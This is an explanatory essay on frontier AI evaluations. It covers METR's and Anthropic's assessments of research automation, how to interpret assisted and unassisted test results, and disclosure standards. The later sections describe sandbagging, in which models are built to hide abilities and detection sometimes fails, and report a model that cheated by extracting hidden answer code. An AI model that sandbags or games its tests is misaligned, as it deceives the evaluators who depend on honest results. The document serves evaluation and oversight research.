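### METR's evaluations of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't set the upper limit and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

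Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A perfect score on the 38 tasks would have made that judgement harder to defend but wouldn't have disproved it, because those tasks mostly don't test whether a model can choose its own goals.

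By September, METR was relying more on information from Anthropic. It based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on that information and on background knowledge about earlier models (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research ability. METR supplemented this with its own tests, including Sunlight, a task in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report.

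Another of these tests was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The task is real AI research in the sense that a faster method would be useful. It is also unusually easy to score, because everyone can agree on how long training took and whether the resulting model is good enough.

The speedrun became central to METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model in the series. METR (2026) called the model a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those where success can be checked reliably. It based this mainly on the model's strong speedrun performance and on information from Anthropic's questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

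Those two conclusions are consistent. Success on the speedrun shows that a model can improve a training method when someone has defined what counts as an improvement. To automate research fully, the model would also have to decide that training speed was the right thing to work on, and notice when it no longer was. A single well-defined task is reasonable evidence for the first conclusion but can't settle the second, which is why METR had to ask people at Anthropic what the model was like to work with.

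### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met either by models that could replace its research staff or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found that the model met neither condition.

On the first condition, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers. On the second, Anthropic's internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It also judged the model's research ability to be equal to or slightly above Mythos 5.1's, and said that outside testing was consistent with its finding.

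The comparison with Mythos 5.1 relies on the earlier assessment of that model, so if everyone had underestimated Mythos 5.1, they would probably have underestimated Opus 5.5 too. Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 5 in the same way, finding it comparable to Mythos 5 and not close to replacing the company's staff. Comparing each model with an earlier one saves work for a company that releases a model every few weeks and can't start afresh each time.

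Outside testing provides a partial check. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. It asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said it wasn't trying to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's without confirming them.

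No set of tasks covers everything researchers do, so deciding whether a model could replace one requires judgement. People who use the model every day are best placed to judge, because they know how often they have to correct it, which mistakes it repeats and whether they would trust it with a project unsupervised. Anthropic surveyed such users among its staff as part of its evidence on Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

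Staff judgement has weaknesses too. Researchers may overlook the time they spend checking the model's work, or overestimate how much of their own work requires special insight. They also have a stake in the answer, since judging the model capable could lead to tighter controls on the tools they use. A task score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, though people still have to choose the tasks.

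### What company records add

Company records can show how much faster the whole organisation is moving, which neither task scores nor opinions measure. When METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the unpublished evidence included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

A model can greatly speed up some research tasks but only modestly speed up the whole project. If programming takes up 40% of a research project and a model makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 64% of the original time (60% for everything else and 4% for programming), so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. This bottleneck would show up in the company's records but not in a coding benchmark.

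Records also measure the model together with all the help it gets. Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, supply context, give the model computing power and discard its bad ideas. A faster pace shows what people and models achieve together, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could run the research alone. Records are therefore a good test of the threshold's second condition but a poor test of its first.

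It is still hard to work out how much of a speed-up is due to AI. A company that hires more people and buys more chips would make faster progress even if its models hadn't improved. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to much more internal information than in its earlier evaluations. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't easily repeat the reasoning. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

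METR's estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.)

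Whether METR's central estimate meets the threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. The estimate roughly meets it if the total pace has to double and AI has to be a large part of the reason. It falls just short if AI has to cause a doubling by itself, as Anthropic's phrase about an "AI-attributable 2×" acceleration suggests. The range from 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that the threshold could be met or missed under either reading.

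Days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He accepted Anthropic's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but thought METR's estimate made the decision on this threshold untenable.

I think the objection is stronger against a confident denial than against a finding of uncertainty. An estimate centred near the threshold can't rule out that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic's declaration that same month rested on its expectations for future models. It doesn't require that Mythos 5.2 can replace anyone, because a company can double its pace while its researchers still choose every experiment.

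## What a result shows about autonomous ability

Some capability thresholds, such as doubling the pace of a company's research, can be met with models that never work alone. Others depend on what a model can do by itself, which evaluators have to infer from tests in which the model almost always had some help.

An example protocol for testing autonomy from METR (2024) covers models that can complete substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. Such a model may hire or manipulate people along the way, and a person may have started it and chosen the goal. By that standard, GPT-4 could have paid its TaskRabbit worker and still counted as autonomous. But the researcher gave it a hint halfway through, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 could complete the task autonomously.

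A prompt can also give a model so much help that its success shows little about its own ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, exclude prompts that effectively supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words, for example, testers may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but they may not give it a dictionary. By their definition, a model has an ability if any reasonable prompt brings it out. It is therefore hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because someone may still find a prompt that works.

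### Four kinds of result

When a model is given help, success is usually weaker evidence that it can do the task alone, and failure is usually stronger evidence that it can't. A model that fails even when given a plan would probably have failed without one.

| Result | What follows about autonomy | What follows about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | Strong evidence that the model can do the task in similar conditions | Strong evidence that anyone with the same access and budget could get it done |
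| Failure alone | Weak evidence against, unless the model had good tools, enough tokens and several runs | Weaker still, because an attacker may add advice that the testers withheld |
| Success with help | Evidence only for the steps that the help left to the model | Strong if an attacker could supply the help, weak if the help needs the answer |
| Failure with help | Strong evidence against, if the help made the task easier | Strong evidence against, if the attacker has no better help to offer |

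A success with help is the hardest result to interpret, because its meaning depends on the kind of help. If the model got only tools, tokens and retries, the success is strong evidence that it could be misused and fairly strong evidence that it can act autonomously. If an expert advised the model, the success mainly shows what attackers with such an expert could do. If the model was given solver code, as in OpenAI's simulated shop, the success is weak evidence of either misuse potential or autonomy.

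Whether a model working alone fails depends on the test as well as the model. For example, better elicitation might have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result on AISI's hardened network.

A failure with help is the most reassuring result, but only if the help made the task easier. A plan can steer a model away from an easier route than the one the testers intended. If OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex a hint about the server's encryption, for instance, the model might never have found the password in the leaked logs. The help also has to match the resources an attacker has. A model that fails with a detailed plan and 2 million tokens might succeed for a criminal who has no plan but can use 100 million tokens.

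### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out a certain attack alone, meaning that it would usually succeed with a good scaffold, plenty of tokens and only the goal. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a test. If R is the result, then

P(can | R) = 0.3 × P(R | can) / [0.3 × P(R | can) + 0.7 × P(R | cannot)].

The numbers in the table are invented. The solo test uses a crude scaffold and a single short run, so a model that can carry out the attack still fails the test half the time.

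| Result | How likely if the model can | How likely if it cannot | New estimate that it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with hints | 5% | 80% | 3% |
| Fails alone in a weak test | 50% | 100% | 18% |
| Succeeds with hints | 95% | 20% | 67% |

If the model fails despite the hints, the estimated chance that it is capable falls from 30% to 2.6%, since 0.3 × 0.05 is 0.015, 0.7 × 0.8 is 0.56, and 0.015 / 0.575 is about 0.026. This estimate depends mostly on the 5%, the chance that a capable model fails despite the hints. If the scaffold often crashes and that chance is really 40%, the estimate falls only to 18%, the same as after the weak solo test. Changing the chance that an incapable model fails from 80% to 60% would raise the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.4%.

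Failing the weak solo test lowers the estimate only a little, because a capable model fails it half the time. With better elicitation, a capable model might fail only 10% of the time, and a failure would then lower the estimate to 4%.

How much a success with hints raises the estimate that a model can do the attack alone depends heavily on the 20%, the chance that hints are enough for a model that can't. If the hints include most of the attack code, that chance might be 80%, and the success would raise the estimate only from 30% to 34%. If they mention only which server to look at first, the chance might be 5%, and the estimate would rise to 89%.

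A model may also fail alone and succeed with hints, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did in OpenAI's simulated shop. If the two results are independent given what the model can do, the invented numbers put the estimate at about 50%. If the testers had used the better solo test, which capable models fail only 10% of the time, the estimate would be 17%. A report that a model needed hints is therefore much more reassuring when the testers tried hard to make it succeed without them.

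The starting estimate matters too. If the model's predecessor nearly managed the attack and the evaluator starts with a 70% estimate that the new model can carry it out, a failure in the weak solo test lowers that estimate to 54%, so the model probably still can.

Evaluators could measure some of these numbers instead of guessing them. For example, they could find out how often a capable model fails a weak test by giving that test to a model that has already completed the attack in a better test.

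### Which failures count

Under METR's 2024 guidance on elicitation, testers may correct spurious failures but not real ones in the final test, so they have to tell the two apart.

A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct it, and if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. For example, the model may hand part of the work back to an imaginary user, or give up with most of its tokens left. A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious only if adding the same text to the prompt for every task would fix it. Testers can therefore tell the model today's date or explain how its tools work. They can't tell it which server holds the password, because failing for lack of a fact specific to one task is a real failure.

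METR's third category, tradeoffs, covers problems that are easy to fix on one task but whose fix may do harm on others. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but if testers tell it to hurry, it may become careless on other tasks. Testers can either correct such failures as they arise or look for a general fix on the development tasks and count the failures that remain.

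When testers find a spurious failure in the final test, METR lets them fix it and either start again or continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is very generous on a long attack, because a model that refuses at the second step hasn't shown that it could complete the other thirty. METR described all these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

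Successes can also be spurious. METR is stricter about discarding these, because a developer could explain away an alarming score by claiming that the successes were spurious. It recommends in its guidance that a task be changed and rerun only if there is a clear bug or if new human attempts show that the task has become much easier.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure, when METR counted it as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

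METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. In the terms of the worked example, METR's own test barely changed the estimate it already had reason to hold. That was sensible, but relying on a trend makes it easy to miss a model that departs from it.

### How large a safety margin should be

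Even after testers have fixed every spurious failure they can find, someone with more time may get the model to perform better. METR's protocol therefore has testers add a safety margin to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. They also declare that the margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

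METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks to see how large such improvements might be. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5% of them. OpenAI's later training raised that to 30% with much the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight actions at every step. The score reached 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

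These results suggest adding a large margin to the score of a model that has not been trained to act as an agent and a modest one to the score of a finished product. The size of the margin can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 38%, adding 8 points brings it to 46%, while adding 26 points, the gain METR attributed to OpenAI's training, brings it to 64%.

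Eight points may also be far too little for some tasks. The Incalmo toolkit, for example, improved Claude Sonnet 4's results on simulated networks by far more. METR's tasks weren't specifically about dangerous abilities, and METR expected that plenty of room for improvement remained.

In METR's GPT-4 figures, OpenAI's training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did, and METR's own work improved it much less. These figures don't support the claim in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, that METR showed elicitation matters much more than the choice of model version. But *Frontier Lag* is right that a claim about ability describes only a test set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited the result.

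METR's protocol also included a very cautious rule for 2024. If a model's horizon was below one hour, a substantial risk of catastrophe seemed unlikely, even if the developer then built a larger version with four times as much computing. The rule is no help with current models, whose horizons are far longer.

### What elicitation can rule out

A safety margin allows for people who will improve on the testers' work, but it may not cover a model that deliberately performs worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treats these as separate problems.

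Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get a model to do through prompting, scaffolding or further training. Generalisation-bounding elicitation sets one on what the model might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that it didn't show in the test.

In the human-bounding argument, a team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the limit holds if the team has at least as much labour and skill as they do. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that similarly ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, and says the developer should explain what it assumes those resources are.

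The argument also assumes that conditions stay the same. A developer can repeat the test when better scaffolds appear, but this protects people only if the developer still controls the model. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to get more out of the model than anyone who might work on it later.

For generalisation-bounding elicitation, a developer can try to rely on prompting a helpful-only model. That requires three premises:

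1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. Those that remain are unlikely.

The list would include sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, and a habit of imitating people on tasks where a human approach works badly. The first premise fails if the developer overlooks something important. The second is plausible for reluctance to cause harm, because training on a few dangerous tasks should reveal and remove it. But a model that sandbagged only on the most important tests might never do so in training, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

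A developer could support the premise that a model isn't sandbagging by showing that it can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores fit the trend from earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood Research thought the models of the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging. That is harder to assume now that METR has observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

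If sandbagging is plausible, the developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the dangerous task itself. This argument has its own premises:

1. A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises the underperformance.
3. Training removes what it penalises.

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with other models, and that task is one of the test tasks, the training does not address the sandbagging.

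The second premise fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise work as good as the model's. This can happen even with a model that is weaker than people overall, because its best strategy may differ from theirs. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training the agents to imitate the experts might make them perform worse.

The third premise fails if there are too few demonstrations, or if the model sandbags so rarely that it hardly affects the training. In reinforcement learning, the model could also avoid trying its best strategies, so training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try. It expects sandbagging to be fairly easy to train away in simple cases, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. However, it considers how well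 elicitation works to be a messy empirical question.

### Models built to hide an ability

To test elicitation, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For programming and other tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning also often worked.

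*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover them, but adjusting the model's internal activity could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

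Le and colleagues then found a way to make the internal adjustments work. They set part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than nudging the activity in a certain direction. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions without retraining. It failed on models with a tougher lock, which redirects the activity again at every step. The method also needs a few examples of the model answering honestly and a few of it sandbagging, which evaluators may not have if they don't know the model's trigger.

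Sandbagging is harder to detect when nobody knows which model is doing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and a blue team tried to identify those two. With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the blue team at first classified only one of the five correctly. It was confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging on a wide range of tasks.

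Prompting had misled the blue team, because many prompts, some of them irrelevant, raised the honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The blue team also suspected an honest model called Yew of sandbagging. The red team had padded this small model to look larger, so its scores were poor for its apparent size. Overestimating a model's ability can therefore make an honest failure look suspicious.

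Fine-tuning did much better. For either sandbagging model, training on one correct demonstration of a task was enough to recover the full ability it had hidden on that task, though the blue team ran out of time before trying this on the second model, Oak. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Oak hid its ability only on hacking puzzles, and demonstrations of other tasks didn't recover it. Redwood Research's example of the model that sandbags only on collusion illustrates the same problem.

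Fine-tuning can also add ability. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking puzzles, although it had hidden only 13 points. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training because their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves. Such a demonstration is help that only someone who already knows the answer can give, even though it is given through training instead of the prompt.

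Reinforcement learning alone is a less dependable way to draw out hidden abilities. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the hidden abilities.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on prompts. If a model imitates a weaker one perfectly, testers can't detect this from its behaviour unless they change the model, for instance by adding noise. Even that may not work, since adding noise unlocked none of the eleven models in Le and colleagues' comparison.

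In the worked example, a capable model that sandbagged perfectly would fail a prompted test every time, just like a model that couldn't do the task, so the evaluator's estimate would stay at 30% however many runs the model failed. Failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same task is much stronger evidence that the model can't do it.

Still, these models hid their abilities because researchers trained them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals. Redwood Research adds that a stress test can cover only abilities that researchers already know how to elicit.

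### Whether assisted or unassisted tests mislead more

Critics of assisted tests argue that they exaggerate autonomy. A single hint can get a model past the one step it can't do, and Oak's extra points show that fine-tuning can add abilities as well as reveal existing ones. If a threshold concerns what a model can do without human help, a developer that counts assisted successes may restrict a model that is no threat on its own and keep it from people who would have used it for defence.

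Critics of unassisted tests argue that these tests understate danger. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound because of the elicitation gap, the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it can do. METR had only days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, while users have months to find better methods. Kapoor and colleagues also want tests to measure a well-supported model at its best.

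Both criticisms are right, because they concern different questions. It is a mistake to use one result to answer both. For example, a model's need for hints doesn't prove that it wouldn't be much use to an expert.

When a developer can't run every test, starting with the test with hints can make a solo test unnecessary. In the worked example, the model would fail the test with hints a little more than half the time, and that failure alone would lower the estimate of autonomous ability to 3%. The developer would need a solo test with good elicitation only if the model passed. This advantage disappears for a model that the developer already expects to be capable. With a starting estimate of 70%, the model would pass the test with hints nearly three times in four, so the developer might as well begin with the solo test.

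## What evaluators publish about the help they gave

A model's failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, and outsiders can't judge that unless they know how the test worked. In a list of scores, a zero from one short run with safeguards on looks the same as a zero from twelve long runs with safeguards off.

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know nine things:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
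|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | An early version, or one that refuses requests, may score lower than the model an attacker would use |
| Scaffold | The same model can do much better or worse in a different scaffold |
| Exact task text | A single sentence may settle the hardest step |
| Starting access | A model that starts inside a network hasn't shown that it can break in |
| Tools, including internet access | Ready-made exploits can replace skill, and a browser can lead to a published solution |
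| Token budget | A low limit cuts off long attacks before they can succeed |
| Runs and scoring rule | The same ability can score 5% on a single run and 46% with 12 attempts |
| Human interventions | One hint can rescue a run that would have failed |
| Transcripts | They let other people check the other eight items |

AISI's account of the Zero Energy range gives the goal, the starting position, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs, and the median time and cost. AISI also discloses a router mistake that helped the models.

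OpenAI describes the set-up of Astra's supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system in similar detail, but doesn't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't work out the success rate as they can for Zero Energy. Two successes in two attempts would mean Astra can attack such software reliably, while two in forty would mean it succeeds only occasionally.

Some of Anthropic's evidence on automated research comes from surveys of its own staff. For these surveys, a reader needs to know how many people answered, what the questions were and how Anthropic counted missing answers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the survey sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

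METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

### Why transcripts matter

Evaluators can be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the open internet. Evaluators writing a report at the time would have listed "no internet access" in good faith.

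Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered this batch in August 2026 while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

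Publishing a small random sample of transcripts would almost certainly not have exposed the mistake. If each of the first three incidents took up one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Small samples are much better at revealing common problems. If a faulty scaffold ruins 10% of runs, 20 random transcripts have an 88% chance of including at least one ruined run.

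### Stein-Perlman's criticism of developers' reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI developers' safety practices, compared the developers' evaluation reports in 2024. He found the reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic broadly similar, and thought DeepMind explained its methods best. Meta left out some details of its methods and results, and he thought it did very little to bring out its models' abilities. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all did poorly at giving outside evaluators access to models before release, and DeepMind was the worst of the three.

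One of his examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. Meta had published a set of hacking tests without trying to elicit the models' best performance. Google researchers applied some basic techniques and raised the score on one class of these tests from 5% to 100%. Meta's original scores had badly understated what models could do.

Stein-Perlman wanted developers to publish their results, tasks and methods. If the tasks were dangerous, developers could publish a small part of them and offer the rest privately to governments, other developers and auditors. Stein-Perlman also wanted developers to test a helpful-only model with good tools, allow many attempts where an attacker could make them, and read the transcripts to find out how often runs failed for trivial reasons. Ideally, they would also publish a random selection of the transcripts.

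He didn't think developers had to publish their scaffolds. A developer could instead show that its scaffold was good by comparing it with the best public scaffold on the same model, or by testing it on a benchmark with known results. The first check is more convincing if it uses the dangerous tasks themselves. A scaffold that is excellent at repairing software may be mediocre at attacking a network, so a good score on a coding benchmark wouldn't prove that the scaffold works well on the dangerous tasks.

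Stein-Perlman treated further training on similar tasks as a bonus. That now looks too lenient, because in the later experiments, training on good demonstrations was often the most dependable way to recover abilities that models had hidden. He also acknowledged that his review was shallow and that he hadn't worked out which tests were good, which matters because a developer could disclose everything about a test that measures nothing important.

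### Developers' reasons for withholding details

Developers have three main reasons for withholding details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The third is that published tasks and solutions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

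The risk of misuse is a very good reason to withhold a working exploit for an unpatched browser or a model's best advice on making a pathogen. But the number of runs, the token budget and a list of what the testers did during a run would hardly help a criminal, so misuse is a poor reason to withhold them. The risk can also pass with time, and OpenAI could name the products Astra broke into once their makers have fixed the flaws.

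Contamination is also a real problem, as when Astra used a remembered flaw on ExploitBench. It justifies keeping the task text and successful transcripts private while a test is in use, but this justification is much weaker once the evaluator retires the test. It never justifies withholding a statement such as "we gave the model a rough plan", which doesn't reveal the plan.

Commercial secrecy matters most in evaluations of AI research. A hacking test can use a fictional company, but evidence that a developer is working faster comes from its actual projects and methods. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same reason might justify withholding details of an unusually good scaffold in a hacking test, but not whether a person intervened.

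### How much academic papers disclose

Secrecy can't fully explain these omissions, because academics with no product to protect leave out many of the same details. *Frontier Lag*, the 2026 audit, identified 18,574 papers that test named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. The auditors could extract the full text of 4,766. The table gives the share of these 4,766 papers that state each setting, counting only papers to which the setting applies.

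| Setting | Papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.18% |

Disclosure is even rarer in abstracts, which are all that many people read. Only 2.2% of the abstracts on models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. Yet the auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, not just the model tested. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers used a small model with no tools.

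Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that state every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. In education, none of 705 papers did so.

Several small omissions can add up. *Frontier Lag* gives the example of nine settings that each leave the model with 95% of its performance. If the effects multiply, the model keeps 63% of its performance (0.95^9). If each setting leaves it with 90%, it keeps 39%. This is only an illustration, because in practice settings can compensate for one another.

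A language model extracted the audit's data, though people checked a sample. Some omissions are probably harmless, because if a paper describes testing a model on exam questions and never mentions tools, the model most likely had none. The auditors can't tell whether the undisclosed settings would have changed any result. They also didn't audit developers' safety tests, so the figures don't show that system cards are equally incomplete. The audit does show that researchers don't always report these settings, even when they have little to hide.

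### Reporting standards

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for authors that includes the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. The auditors want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to require it for grants.

Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the iPhone app experiment, surveyed long evaluations in which people may intervene. Almost all lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what was measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside ability. They recommend that evaluators record precisely when, why and how people intervened. For example, "The scaffold crashed after six hours and a researcher restarted it" is more useful than "with minimal human help", which doesn't tell readers what the help was.

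They also ask evaluators to state what would follow from a success and to publish the logs. Other people can use the logs to check the researchers' claims and look for things the researchers missed, although they can't repeat a test that depended on Apple's reviewers.

In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, which model version they used and how they elicited its abilities. They should also report how the result affected their conclusions about risk and how people performed on the same test, because a model's score of 60% on a virology test, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing what an expert or a novice would score.

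### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to running tests that reflect how people will use the model, including its tools and scaffold. They must also guard against sandbagging. A test with a crude scaffold and one short run would be hard to defend under these rules.

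However, the detailed report goes to the EU's AI Office, and developers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore know far less than the regulator about what help a model had.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

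But the law doesn't specify how to elicit a model's abilities or require developers to list scaffolds, token budgets or hints. A company could comply with a summary that leaves out most of the nine items in the first table. Europe's rules are better than California's at making developers test properly, but worse at informing the public that a test took place. Neither set of rules guarantees that readers will learn whether a person helped during a run.

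### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator can examine details that a developer won't publish, but the developer usually sets the terms. METR states those terms alongside its findings, and they vary. For its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR wrote a summary without payment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers see only that text, so they can't tell what Anthropic changed, if anything.

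Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another METR review or redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can make the published reviews misleading as a group even if each one is honest, because the public might never hear about a review that a company blocked.

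METR's newer terms partly solve this problem. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know that much of the case depends on it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

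Reviewers who see the full version of a report can also judge whether its redactions are reasonable, which readers of the public version can't do. Anthropic gave METR the full version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them.

### What deeper access adds

An evaluator with ten days and access only to the model can measure its score, but may not know whether the developer has a better scaffold or has trained the model in a way that makes the score misleading. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions from METR. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its measurements of the model's abilities. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model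 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

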